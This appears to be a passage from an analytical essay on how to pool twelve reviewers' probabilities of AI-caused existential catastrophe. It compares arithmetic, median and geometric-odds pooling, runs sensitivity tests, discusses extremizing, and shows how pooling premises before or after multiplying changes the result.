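*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, which also estimates risks from advanced AI, puts the gap between the reviewers' highest and lowest estimates at about six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Soares's 77% is 3.85 million times Thorstad's 0.00002%, a gap of about 6.6 orders of magnitude. Most of that gap comes from the two lowest estimates, Anonymous 2's and Thorstad's. The ten reviewers from Soares down to Garfinkel, the third lowest, span only 2.3 orders of magnitude, and the other 4.3 lie between Garfinkel and Thorstad.

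In percentage points, the answers instead cluster at the low end. The nine lowest are between zero and 12%, and the three highest are spread over the next 65 points.

The arithmetic pool is the mean of the probabilities, so the high answers largely determine it. Kokotajlo's and Soares's answers make up 70% of the sum, and Lifland's brings the share to 85%. If Thorstad had answered 0.4%, twenty thousand times his actual figure, the arithmetic pool would have risen by 0.03 percentage points.

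The geometric-odds pool depends on ratios, so it gives very low answers much more weight. Thorstad and Anonymous 2 supply about half of the sum of log-odds. That share is an imperfect measure of influence because it partly depends on the scale's zero being at 50%. But these two are also the furthest from the average log-odds of −4.35, at 11.1 and 7.2 units below it. Soares, the furthest above, is 5.6 units away.

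None of the twelve reviewers gave a probability as close to 100% as Thorstad's is to 0%. A reviewer who is nearly certain of catastrophe would affect the geometric-odds pool as much as one who is nearly certain of safety. If Soares had answered 99.99998%, the mirror image of Thorstad's answer, instead of 77%, the geometric-odds pool would have been 4.1%, and the arithmetic pool would have risen only to 18.7%.

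The median depends on order alone. Soares counts as one person above the middle, and would count the same if he had answered 10%.

### Leaving reviewers out

The simplest test of one person's influence is to remove that person and pool the other eleven.

| Reviewer left out | Arithmetic pool | Median pool | Geometric-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.8% | 2.75% | 1.3% |
| Thorstad | 18.3% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
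| Anonymous 2 | 18.3% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Garfinkel | 18.3% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 18.3% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Wallace | 18.1% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 18.1% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Tarsney | 18.0% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Nanda | 17.5% | 2% | 1.1% |
| Levinstein | 17.2% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Lifland | 15.6% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Kokotajlo | 12.4% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Soares | 11.3% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Kokotajlo and Soares | 5.9% | 2% | 0.4% |
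| Thorstad and Anonymous 2 | 20.1% | 6.25% | 7.4% |
| All four | 7.4% | 2.75% | 3.3% |

Removing Soares lowers the arithmetic pool by a third, and also removing Kokotajlo lowers it to 5.9%, close to Carlsmith's original estimate. Removing Thorstad multiplies the geometric-odds pool by 2.7, and also removing Anonymous 2 raises it to 7.4%. With all four removed, the arithmetic pool is a little over twice the geometric-odds pool, down from thirteen times, so most of the gap comes from how the two rules handle these four reviewers' probabilities.

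That is not a reason to discard the four. They include the reviewers who disagreed most with Carlsmith, and Soares explained his reasons at length. Removing people because their answers are extreme assumes that the middle of the group is right, which is part of what pooling is meant to test.

The median changes little when one reviewer is removed. It becomes 3.5% if that reviewer was in the lower half and 2% if they were in the upper half, however extreme their answer was. It can change more when two reviewers are removed from the same half. Without Thorstad and Anonymous 2, it rises to 6.25%, because the middle two answers are then Tarsney's 3.5% and Nanda's 9%. Removing Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner instead would have the same effect. With only twelve reviewers, the median depends heavily on the few answers near the middle.

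For the arithmetic and geometric-odds pools, a short formula gives every single-person entry in the table. If x is a reviewer's answer and m is the average of all twelve, the average of the other eleven is

m + (m − x)/11

The formula uses probabilities for the arithmetic pool and log-odds for the geometric-odds pool. Soares's 77% is 60.2 percentage points above the arithmetic pool, so removing him lowers the pool by 60.2/11, or 5.5 points. Thorstad's log-odds are 11.1 units below the average, so removing him raises the average by about one unit, from −4.35 to −3.34. Adding one unit to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

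### What happens when one reviewer changes their mind

People revise their forecasts more often than they withdraw them. Suppose one reviewer multiplies their odds by k while the other eleven stay put. That adds ln k to one of the twelve log-odds, so it adds (ln k)/12 to the average. Converting back to odds:

new pooled odds = old pooled odds × k^(1/12)

When one reviewer in a group of n changes their odds by some factor, the pooled odds change by that factor raised to the power 1/n, whoever the reviewer is and whatever odds they started from. With 12 reviewers, a tenfold change in one person's odds changes the pooled odds by a factor of 1.21, a thousandfold change by 1.78, and a millionfold change by 3.16. To double the pooled odds, one reviewer would have to raise their own by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096.

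An ordinary change of opinion by one reviewer therefore moves the geometric-odds pool only a little. If Aschenbrenner doubled his odds, the pooled odds would rise by only 6%. A misplaced zero in Thorstad's answer would move the pool from 1.3% to 1.5% or 1.1%, depending on the direction. Thorstad's answer has a large effect on the pool because his odds are more than 100,000 times smaller than those of most of the other reviewers. If he raised his answer to 1%, he would multiply his odds by about 50,000, and the pool would rise to 3.1%.

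Thorstad alone could raise the geometric-odds pool to 5% only by answering about 80%, which is above Soares's lower limit. The pool would also reach 5% if he and Anonymous 2 both answered 0.64%, slightly more than Aschenbrenner. Lowering the arithmetic pool to 5% would take at least as drastic a change, since Kokotajlo and Soares would both have to answer 0.3%, less than Garfinkel.

In the arithmetic pool, a change of d percentage points in one answer moves the pool by d/12 points. An answer can change by at most 100 points, so one reviewer can move the pool by at most 8.3 points. If only one of these reviewers changed their answer, the pool could fall as low as 10.4%, if Soares went to zero, or rise as high as 25.1%, if Thorstad went to 100%.

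Changing one reviewer's answer can put the median anywhere from 2% to 6.25%. If Wallace dropped from 2% to almost zero, the median would stay the same, but if he went above 9%, it would rise to 6.25%. Small and large changes can therefore have the same effect on the median, or none at all.

The geometric-odds pool has no such limits. Because it multiplies the reviewers' odds together, a single answer of exactly zero would set the pool to zero, whatever the other eleven reviewers believed. An answer of exactly 100% would set it to 100%, and if one reviewer gave each, the formula would be undefined. None of the twelve gave either answer as their final probability, but the calculation still needs a rule for answers very close to 0 or 100%.

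### Floors, bounds and other readings

One such policy is a floor, which raises every answer below a chosen level to that level. Someone might use a floor if they doubt that people can tell 0.001% from 0.00002% on a question like this. The next table shows the effects of two floors and of other ways of reading or extending the twelve answers.

| Change to the answers | Arithmetic pool | Median pool | Geometric-odds pool |
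|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 2.75% | 1.3% |
| Floor of 0.1% | 16.8% | 2.75% | 3.7% |
| Floor of 1% | 17.0% | 2.75% | 6.1% |
| Anonymous 2 at 0.0001% | 16.8% | 2.75% | 1.1% |
| Anonymous 2 at 0.5% | 16.8% | 2.75% | 2.1% |
| Soares at 69% | 16.1% | 2.75% | 1.2% |
| Soares at 95% | 18.3% | 2.75% | 1.5% |
| Anonymous 2 and Soares both left out | 12.4% | 2.75% | 1.5% |
| Kokotajlo at his chain product, 43.5% | 15.0% | 2.75% | 1.2% |
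| Carlsmith added at 5% | 15.9% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Carlsmith added at 10% | 16.3% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

The floors make by far the most difference, but they affect only the geometric-odds pool. A floor of 0.1% raises only Thorstad's and Anonymous 2's answers, yet it nearly triples the result. A floor of 1% also raises Garfinkel's 0.4% and Aschenbrenner's 0.5%, which are not especially unusual answers. At a floor of about 0.5%, the pool equals Carlsmith's 5%. The choice of floor, which has nothing to do with AI, can therefore determine whether the geometric-odds pool is above or below his estimate.

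A floor can also only raise the pooled figure. A matching ceiling of 99% or 99.9% would change nothing, because the highest answer is 77%. Anyone who pools these reviews with a floor should report the result without it too.

The two bounds matter less. Anonymous 2's true answer may be far below 0.001%, but using a tenth of that figure lowers the geometric-odds pool only to 1.1%. If the reviewer's Catastrophe figure came from a misreading, their separate answers allow at most about 0.5%, the value in the table, and with that value the pool is still only 2.1%.

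For Soares, 69% is his off-the-cuff result from the six-premise version, and 95% is an arbitrary higher value. His answer of "above 77%" leaves less than two percentage points of uncertainty in the arithmetic pool, which would be 18.7% if his true answer were 100%. The geometric-odds pool has no firm upper or lower limit, because Soares's probability could be arbitrarily close to 100% and Anonymous 2's arbitrarily close to zero. Neither reviewer's exact probability affects the median, since Soares is clearly above it and Anonymous 2 is clearly below it.

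Replacing Kokotajlo's 65% with his chain product lowers the arithmetic pool by almost two percentage points. That is a large change compared with what most other reviewers contribute. Levinstein's 12%, for example, adds only one point.

Carlsmith is not one of the twelve, but he could reasonably be counted because he probably studied the question longer than most of them did. Adding his 5% as a thirteenth estimate hardly changes any of the figures. The arithmetic pool falls to 15.9%, the geometric-odds pool rises to 1.4%, and the median becomes 3.5%, because Tarsney's estimate is now the middle one. Using 10% for Carlsmith instead gives the same median and moves the other two figures by less than half a percentage point.

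### How the pools changed as reviews came in

Ten of the reviews appeared in December 2021. Their arithmetic pool was 15.9%, their median 2% and their geometric-odds pool 0.7%. Lifland's 30%, added in October 2022, raised the arithmetic pool to 17.2% and the geometric-odds pool to 1.0%, and left the median at 2%. Levinstein's 12%, added in July 2023, produced the current figures. It lowered the arithmetic pool slightly, because it was below the average, but raised the median and the geometric-odds pool.

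Adding two reviewers with fairly moderate estimates therefore almost doubled the geometric-odds pool, though nobody changed their mind. Those two made up a sixth of the group, and in a group this small the pooled figure depends a good deal on who agrees to take part.

The economist's unpublished review could have moved the figures again. If it contained a final probability, adding it would put the median between 2% and 3.5% and the arithmetic pool between 15.5% and 23.2%, whatever that probability was. The geometric-odds pool would be between 1.1% and 2.1% if the economist's answer was between 0.1% and 90%, but an answer as low as Thorstad's could make it lower.

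## When each pooling rule is justified

The arithmetic pool of the twelve final probabilities is about thirteen times the geometric-odds pool. Which one to prefer depends on how people's answers relate to each other and to the truth, and the answers alone don't show that. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out what each rule assumes about two reports on the same yes-or-no question. Averaging the probabilities is exactly right if the reports describe alternative cases and only one case applies. For example, a question might mention Cambridge without saying which one. If a yes is 30% likely for Cambridge in England and 80% likely for Cambridge in Massachusetts, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 55%.

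If two people instead have separate evidence about the same case, any average is too moderate. Two people who start at 50%, see independent evidence and each arrive at 80% should jointly be at 94%, because their odds of 4 multiply to 16. Averaging the log-odds is exact if both people report twice the log-odds their evidence supports, because averaging halves the total and cancels the exaggeration. It is also exact if both people have the same evidence, but then their answers are identical and every kind of average gives the same result.

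None of these situations closely resembles twelve people disagreeing about one report, so the arguments for each rule depend on general principles and on how well the rule has done elsewhere.

### The case for averaging the odds

Jaime Sevilla, a researcher in AI forecasting, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because of a property called external Bayesianity. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, describe it as the requirement that a group get the same result whether it pools its probabilities before or after updating them on new evidence.

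Suppose two experts put an event at 50% and 10%, then learn something that both consider nine times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's odds by nine. Odds of 1 become 9 and odds of 1/9 become 1, so the experts are now at 90% and 50%, and their geometric-odds pool is 75%. Pooling first gives 25%, or odds of 1/3, and multiplying those by nine gives odds of 3, again 75%. With the arithmetic pool the order matters, because the result is 70% if the experts update first but 79% if they pool at 30% and then update.

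A critic of Sevilla's argued that external Bayesianity is a fault, because evidence about the event is also evidence about the experts. Suppose new information had a 90% chance of appearing if the event was going to happen and a 10% chance otherwise. Overall, the first expert gave it a 50% chance of appearing and the second gave it 18%. When it appears, the first expert deserves more weight for having predicted it better, about 74% to 26%. An arithmetic pool of their updated probabilities with those weights is 79%, the same as pooling first and then updating. So averaging probabilities is consistent too, provided the group also updates each expert's weight.

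Baccelli and Stewart have a stronger result for people who share a prior (their probabilities before seeing the evidence) and each privately learn something true. Geometric pooling can reproduce what these people would believe if they combined everything they had learned, and arithmetic pooling cannot, except in trivial cases. Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate the difference in *Geometric Pooling* with two coin tosses. Both people start by giving heads-heads and tails-tails a probability of 1/3 each, and the two mixed sequences 1/6 each. One person sees that the first toss is heads and the other sees that the second is tails, so the sequence must be heads-tails. A geometric pool gives zero to any sequence that either person has ruled out, so heads-tails gets probability 1, whereas the arithmetic pool gives it 1/3.

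Pettigrew and Weisberg think this result gives the geometric pool only limited support. Other rules pass the same test, and people with different priors may not want to mix those priors. The result also requires a probability for every possible sequence. If the two people reported only their probability of heads-tails, both would answer 1/3, and both rules would give 1/3 even though that sequence is certain. The reviewers did not give Open Philanthropy probabilities for anything close to a full list of possible futures, and there is no sign that they shared a prior.

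Baccelli and Stewart also discuss the common objection that a single zero acts as a veto in a geometric pool. In the coin example the veto is appropriate, because each zero is based on something a person saw. Thorstad's 0.00002% is close to a veto, but he reached it by assessing an argument, not by observing something that rules out catastrophe.

Sevilla's second reason is that the arithmetic pool ignores informed people who give extreme answers. He imagines an outsider who says 10% and a well-informed insider who says either 0.1% or 0.01%. The arithmetic pool is about 5% in both cases, while the geometric-odds pool is 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second. The critic replied that anyone who knows the insider is better informed should give the insider more weight, whichever pooling rule they use.

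Whether 1.04% is the better answer depends on what the insider knows. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that when two people have watched separate large samples of equal size, the average of their predictions is close to the prediction from all the data. Suppose the outsider has seen a machine fail 100 times in 1,000 trials, and the insider has seen it fail once in another 1,000. Together they have seen 101 failures in 2,000 trials, or 5.05%, which is the arithmetic pool. If the insider has instead found and repaired the fault, even 0.33% may be too high. The reviews don't suggest that Thorstad or Anonymous 2 had that kind of inside knowledge.

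### What the accuracy tests cover

The geometric mean of odds also has a good record on questions with known answers. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al., 2014) compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions that 1,300 forecasters had answered. It used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median. An extremized version, which moves the pooled probability further from 50%, did best.

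An analyst who goes by Simon M later tested several rules on 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the typical question had 78 forecasters. He also used the log score, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is again better, but the log score penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. He calculated each pool twice, once with extra weight on recent forecasts and once with equal weights.

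| Rule | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted | Log score, recent forecasts weighted | Brier score, equal weights | Log score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |

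The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median in every column. But giving recent forecasts more weight improved each pool by more than switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds did.

Sevilla's critic suggested that averaging log-odds did better because it tends to give more extreme results than averaging probabilities, and those score better when forecasters are underconfident. Sevilla tested this by extremizing both pools, each by the factor that suited it best. The Brier scores were then the same, but the geometric pool kept a small lead on the log score. This suggests the advantage is real, at least on Metaculus, though most of it may come from correcting underconfidence.

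It is much less clear that the advantage carries over to the reviewers. Simon M's script placed every Metaculus forecast on a scale from 1% to 99%, so any two forecasters' odds could differ by at most a factor of 9,801. Soares's odds are about 17 million times Thorstad's. The rule that did well on Metaculus therefore included a 1% floor. Applying that floor to the reviewers would raise four of their answers and put their geometric-odds pool at 6.1%.

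An older experiment has a similar limit. Seaver (1978) had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions, and the two rules performed about equally well. But the probabilities ran from 5% to 95%, and seven of the twelve reviewers are below 5%. Sevilla simulated 100,000 sets of ten forecasts and found that when most forecasts are between 10% and 90%, the two pools typically differ by no more than about three percentage points, compared with 15.5 for the reviewers.

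Simulations by Tammet and colleagues support the same conclusion. When averaging the probabilities was exactly right, averaging the log-odds instead worsened the log score by only 0.002 bits per question (bits are the units of the base-2 log score). When the two sources had independent evidence, both averages scored noticeably worse than multiplying the odds, by 0.089 and 0.070 bits. The reported probabilities in that simulation were all between 5% and 95%. In that range, choosing the wrong average worsens the score only slightly, and tests on ordinary questions can't show how much it would worsen the score when one answer is 0.00002%.

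Very low probabilities are also extremely hard to test. If Thorstad's figure were correct for some class of events, a researcher would need about five million questions to expect a single occurrence. The questions that matter most here may never supply usable feedback. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes feedback on accuracy in this field as slow and proxies for long-run outcomes as hard to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody can calibrate forecasters on artificial general intelligence directly, and proposes tracking their accuracy on milestones six to 24 months away. Good scores on such milestones would help identify whom to trust, but they wouldn't show how to combine one person's 0.001% with another's 65%.

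No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested these rules against outcomes for probabilities below 1%. The nearest recent work, *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025), combined up to 90 methods of forecasting how bad extreme losses would be on six stock indices. A trimmed mean and a method that averages probabilities were among the most accurate. Both predicted more extreme losses than a simple average did, because the 90 methods tended to underestimate risk. That is mildly encouraging for people who worry that pools understate rare dangers, but stock markets produce new results to test forecasts against every trading day. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament on existential risks, includes finding better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts in the plans it describes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also,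 we're hiring!)*. So it is uncertain how much the very low answers mean even before anyone pools them.

### If one reviewer is right

The arithmetic mean is exactly right if one of the estimates is correct and nobody knows which. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who otherwise favours averaging the odds, pointed this out in reply to Sevilla. If wᵢ is the probability that reviewer i is the one who is right, and pᵢ is that reviewer's answer, the probability of catastrophe is

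w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₂p₁₂

Giving everyone a weight of 1/12 produces the arithmetic pool of 16.8%. If Thorstad is right, the risk is negligible, but that doesn't affect how high it is if Soares is right.

The philosopher Toby Ord used a bet to show that the choice of pooling rule can change a decision. One option is worth 10 for certain. The other is worth 500 with some unknown probability and otherwise nothing. One expert puts that probability at 10% and another at 0.1%. The arithmetic pool is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25 and therefore better than the certain 10. The geometric-odds pool is about 1%, which makes the gamble worth about 5 and therefore worse.

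Suppose the second expert answers 0.0000001% instead. The arithmetic pool stays at about 5%, but the geometric-odds pool drops to about 0.001%, and the gamble isn't worth taking even if the prize rises to 500,000. If the second expert answered exactly zero, no prize would be large enough. Ord thought this was clearly wrong when one of the two experts still gives a 10% chance of winning.

Ord didn't conclude that the arithmetic mean is always best. In another of his examples, two experts put the annual chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic pool implies an expected lifespan of about 20 years, and the geometric-odds pool about 100. Ord preferred to calculate the lifespan under each expert's figure and average the results, which gives (10 + 1,000)/2 = 505 years. The pooled probabilities go wrong because they stay fixed, even though each year the institution survives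 is evidence that the more optimistic expert was right. Pooling into a single figure loses information about the spread of opinion, which matters for decisions like this.

### Rival assumptions or considered views

Sevilla agreed that the arithmetic mean is right for estimates that start from mutually exclusive assumptions. For example, someone might make one forecast of when transformative AI will arrive assuming that it will resemble today's neural networks, and another assuming that it will come from emulated brains. The forecaster should then average the two, weighting each by the probability of its assumption. Sevilla thought Ord's bet implicitly treats the two experts as if they started from such assumptions. He still preferred the geometric mean for all-things-considered views, which already allow for the chance that the expert's own assumptions are wrong. He called this intuition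 "a poor argument" and said the exchange had left him a lot less confident.

The reviewers appear to have given considered views. Open Philanthropy asked for their subjective probabilities, not the results of a particular model, and several answers look hedged, such as Garfinkel's 15% for Alignment difficulty.

The two lowest answers are hard to read as hedged views. If Thorstad had allowed even a 1% chance that Carlsmith's 5% was right, his answer would have been at least 0.05%, which is 2,500 times the figure he gave. The same allowance would put Anonymous 2's answer at no less than 50 times the stated limit. Soares's answer leaves much more room for doubt, since up to 23% could reflect the possibility that he is wrong. So the answers that look least hedged pull the geometric-odds pool down the most. Sevilla's distinction therefore counts against using his default rule on this group without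 some adjustment.

One compromise is to average the odds among reviewers who see the problem in similar ways and then average the probabilities across the camps. Suppose Lifland, Kokotajlo and Soares form a worried camp and the other nine a less worried one. The geometric-odds pool is 58% for the worried camp and 0.27% for the other. Weighting the camps by their size gives 14.7%, not far below the arithmetic pool. With a 5% chance that the worried camp is right, the result is 3.2%, and with an 8% chance it is about 5%. (These figures are calculated from the spreadsheet, and other ways of drawing the line between the camps would change them.)

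The result then depends almost entirely on how likely the worried camp is to be right. The size of each camp is poor evidence of that, because Open Philanthropy did not choose the reviewers at random. The plain arithmetic pool has the same weakness, because it treats all twelve reviewers as equally likely to be right, which nobody has argued. When Tammet and colleagues simulated alternative cases with probabilities of 70% and 30%, weighting them equally worsened the log score by 0.022 bits per question. That is more than ten times the loss from averaging the log-odds in the simulation where the cases were equally likely.

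### Scoring rules and the median

The computer scientist Eric Neyman connected the choice of pooling rule to the choice of scoring rule. Suppose that two experts answer 10% and 50%, and a forecaster copies one of them at random. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. Answering 30% instead lowers the penalty by 0.04 in either case, and no other answer guarantees as large a reduction. Under the log score, the expected penalties from copying at random are 1.498 and 0.399, and the answer with the largest guaranteed reduction is 25%, which lowers both by about 0.11. The largest guaranteed reduction therefore comes from the arithmetic pool under the Brier score and from the geometric-odds pool under the log score.

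Neyman thought the same judgement should guide the choice of scoring rule and the choice of pooling rule. Someone who sees an important difference between 0.01% and 1% has a reason to use the log score and average log-odds, while someone who would round both to zero may as well use the Brier score and average probabilities. He didn't advise people to match the pooling rule to the score they will face, since the geometric mean had done better on Metaculus with both scores.

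Tammet and colleagues express the difference in terms of decisions. A precaution that costs a fraction c of the loss it prevents is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above c. The Brier score weights mistakes at every threshold equally, while the log score weights them by 1/(c(1−c)). Under the log score, a mistake about whether a risk is above 1% therefore counts about 25 times as much as one about whether it is above 50%. Small thresholds matter for existential catastrophe because even expensive precautions cost little compared with what they would protect.

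However, caring about small probabilities doesn't guarantee that the geometric-odds pool is closer to the truth. If the true probability of catastrophe is above about 6%, the arithmetic pool of the reviewers' probabilities has the better expected log score. For the Brier score, the threshold is about 9%. A reader therefore already needs a fairly good idea of the risk to know which pool will score better.

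The median is easier to defend when some answers may be bad. Sevilla recommends it for data with badly calibrated outliers that nobody can identify and remove. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, the median improved on the baseline pool of all thirty forecasts, probably because outliers influenced it less.

The median also largely avoids the choice between probabilities and log-odds, because the answers rank in the same order on both scales. The scale matters only when the two middle answers are averaged, which gives the reviewers a median of 2.65% on the log-odds scale instead of 2.75%. But the median ignores how far people are from the middle, even when they have good reasons. On Metaculus it did worse than the geometric mean of odds, though on 330 more recent questions the difference in log score was only 0.004. It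 is a reasonable choice for someone who distrusts the reviewers' extreme answers at both ends, but nobody has a track record on this question that would show whether the distrust is fair.

### Extremizing

Averages can understate what a group knows. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who start from the same prior about a coin's bias and watch separate sets of 100 tosses. One sees 70 heads and the other 30. If they geometrically pool their probabilities for every possible bias, they get the same result as someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, although together they have seen 100 in 200. The pool favors the right biases, but too weakly. Extremizing is meant to correct this by multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1.

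An extremizing factor of 1.5 lowers the reviewers' geometric-odds pool from 1.3% to 0.15%, and a factor of 2.5 lowers it to 0.002%. These are large changes, and the right factor isn't settled. Satopää and colleagues put the best factor for their questions between about 1.2 and 3.9, but they could only calculate it after the outcomes were known. On Metaculus, a factor of 2.5 made the log score worse. Sevilla then tried 1.5 on recent questions, and it beat the other rules. Simon M objected that some factor will nearly always help in hindsight. He added that the site's forecasters had become much less underconfident since 2020, so a factor that suited their old forecasts might make new ones less accurate.

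Neyman and Tim Roughgarden (2021) instead derived a factor from theory in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* The factor approaches 1.73 for large groups and is 1.64 for a group of twelve, which would take the reviewers' pool to 0.08%. Their proof concerns estimates of quantities, and Neyman warned Sevilla that applying it to log-odds was a stretch and that the factor should ideally come from data. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which pools forecasts from language models, does this by fitting the coefficients of its pools to past forecasts. The reviewers have no comparable set of past forecasts.

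The reviewers all worked from Carlsmith's report, and this shared information is a good reason not to make their pooled probability more extreme. For two well-calibrated sources, Tammet and colleagues found that the best extremizing factor is 2 if the evidence is independent, 1 if it is identical and about 1.2 if half of it is shared. Multiplying together the evidence implied by the reviewers' twelve answers, as if it were independent, would give an absurdly low risk of about 1 in 400 million, even if they had all started from 5%.

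Extremizing also depends on the assumed starting point. *Skew-Adjusted Extremization* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2022) defines extremizing as moving a pool directly away from a reference value. Multiplying the log-odds makes that value 50%, which suits questions that could easily go either way, but few people would start from an even chance of existential catastrophe. With a factor of 1.5, the reviewers' pool falls to 0.64% if the reference value is 5% and rises to 4.4% if it is 0.1%. People therefore need to agree on where the reviewers started before they can tell in which direction to extremize.

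### When no average is right

Ord also found a case in which every kind of average fails. Someone shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and deals one each to A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards, and each privately gives C a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, because whoever held it would have given C no chance. C must therefore have the king and is certain to win, but any average of the two answers is 50%.

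The error can also go the other way. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) describes two experts who forecast the chance of an event each day over a period split into three equal parts. One gives 1/3 in the first two parts and 2/3 in the last, while the other gives 2/3 in the first part and 1/3 in the last two. If both are calibrated, meaning that events they put at 1/3 happen a third of the time and events they put at 2/3 happen two-thirds of the time, then the event must happen on two-thirds of the days in the first and last parts and never in the middle part, when both experts give 1/3.

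In both examples, the experts' answers give more information together than separately, but extracting it requires knowing how the experts reached them. Neyman and Roughgarden's extremizing factor doesn't help with the cards, because their proof requires each additional forecast to add less information than the one before. Here the second player's 50% adds more than the first, since one alone reveals very little about C's card and the two together determine it.

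The right pooled probability also depends on which of the reviewers' reasons are correct. Wallace and Anonymous 1 both gave a final probability of 2%, so any average of the two is 2%, but they reached it for nearly opposite reasons. If Wallace is right to doubt Timelines and Anonymous 1 is right to doubt High-impact failures, Wallace's Timelines figure should be multiplied by Anonymous 1's figures for the other five premises, which gives 0.25%. If both are mistaken, Anonymous 1's Timelines figure should be multiplied by Wallace's figures for the later premises, which gives about 15%.

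## Pooling each step before multiplying

Wallace and Anonymous 1 both answered 2%, but replacing some of Wallace's premise probabilities with Anonymous 1's gives very different totals. Pooling each premise separately and then multiplying the six pooled probabilities mixes the reviewers' answers in a similar way, so the result can be far from the one obtained by multiplying each reviewer's own probabilities first and then pooling the products.

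Nine of the twelve reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises (all but Wallace, Soares and Anonymous 2). The next table shows the results of pooling their probabilities before and after multiplying, calculated from the public spreadsheet.

| Rule | Pool each premise, then multiply | Multiply each reviewer's premises, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| Median pool | 9.6% | 3.5% |
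| Geometric-odds pool | 4.6% | 1.35% |

The right-hand column differs from the pools of the twelve final probabilities because it excludes three reviewers and uses Kokotajlo's chain product of 43.5% instead of his final probability of 65%.

When the premises are pooled before multiplying, all three rules give figures within a factor of two of Carlsmith's 5%, whereas when each reviewer's answers are multiplied before pooling, the highest figure is about eight times the lowest. Multiplying averages hides how differently the nine people see the whole problem, so the closer agreement in the first column is not a reason to trust it. The 9.6% is close to the reviewer median of 9.15% published with the interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, which supports the guess that its makers multiplied the median answers to the premises.

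### Worry at one step and worry at the next

Suppose one reviewer gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. The average for each step is 50%, and 50% × 50% is 25%. But multiplying each reviewer's probabilities first gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Multiplying the averages treats a 90% on the first step as equally likely to be paired with a 90% or a 10% on the second, though neither reviewer gave 90% to one step and 10% to the other.

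For two premises with answers a and b, the gap between the two orders is exactly the covariance:

average of (a × b) = (average of a) × (average of b) + cov(a, b)

The covariance is the average, over reviewers, of the product of each reviewer's distances from the mean on the two premises. In the example, one reviewer is 40 points above the mean on both premises and the other is 40 points below on both. Each product is therefore 0.16, so the covariance is 16%, the difference between 25% and 41%.

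Among the nine reviewers, 12 of the 15 pairs of premises have a positive correlation. The strongest is between Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment, at 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Thorstad gave extremely low answers to both, but the correlation is still 0.86 without him. The main exception is Timelines and Incentives. Thorstad and Anonymous 1 thought APS systems were likely to be feasible by 2070 but were doubtful about the incentives to build them, while Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner thought the reverse.

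Most of the gap between the two arithmetic figures also remains without Thorstad's estimates. Pooling premises first then gives 7.8%, and pooling products first gives 12.6%.

### Weighting each answer by the earlier steps

It is possible to average the premises one at a time and still get 11.2%, but the reviewers can't all have equal weight at every step. Let qᵢ be the probability that reviewer i gives to all the earlier steps happening, and pᵢ the probability that reviewer i gives to the next step if they do. The arithmetic pool puts the probability of getting through the earlier steps at

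(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

and the probability of getting through the next one as well at

(q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / n

A conditional probability is the second of these divided by the first, so the pooled probability for the next step is

(q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)

This is an average of the reviewers' answers in which each person's weight is proportional to qᵢ. The calculation for Disempowerment looks like this.

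| Reviewer | Probability of the four earlier steps | Share of the weight | Answer on Disempowerment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.0045% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Garfinkel | 1.8% | 1.2% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 1 | 3.6% | 2.5% | 90% | 2.2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 5.2% | 3.6% | 20% | 0.7% |
| Tarsney | 8.8% | 6.1% | 50% | 3.0% |
| Nanda | 14.3% | 9.9% | 64% | 6.3% |
| Levinstein | 25.4% | 17.4% | 50% | 8.7% |
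| Lifland | 39.5% | 27.2% | 80% | 21.7% |
| Kokotajlo | 46.8% | 32.2% | 95% | 30.6% |

The contributions add up to 73.7%, compared with a plain average of 53.3%. Lifland and Kokotajlo together have 59% of the weight. Anonymous 1's 90% gets little weight because that reviewer gave only a 3.6% chance of misaligned AI systems ever doing a trillion dollars of damage.

The same rule applied to every premise recovers the arithmetic pool of the chain products.

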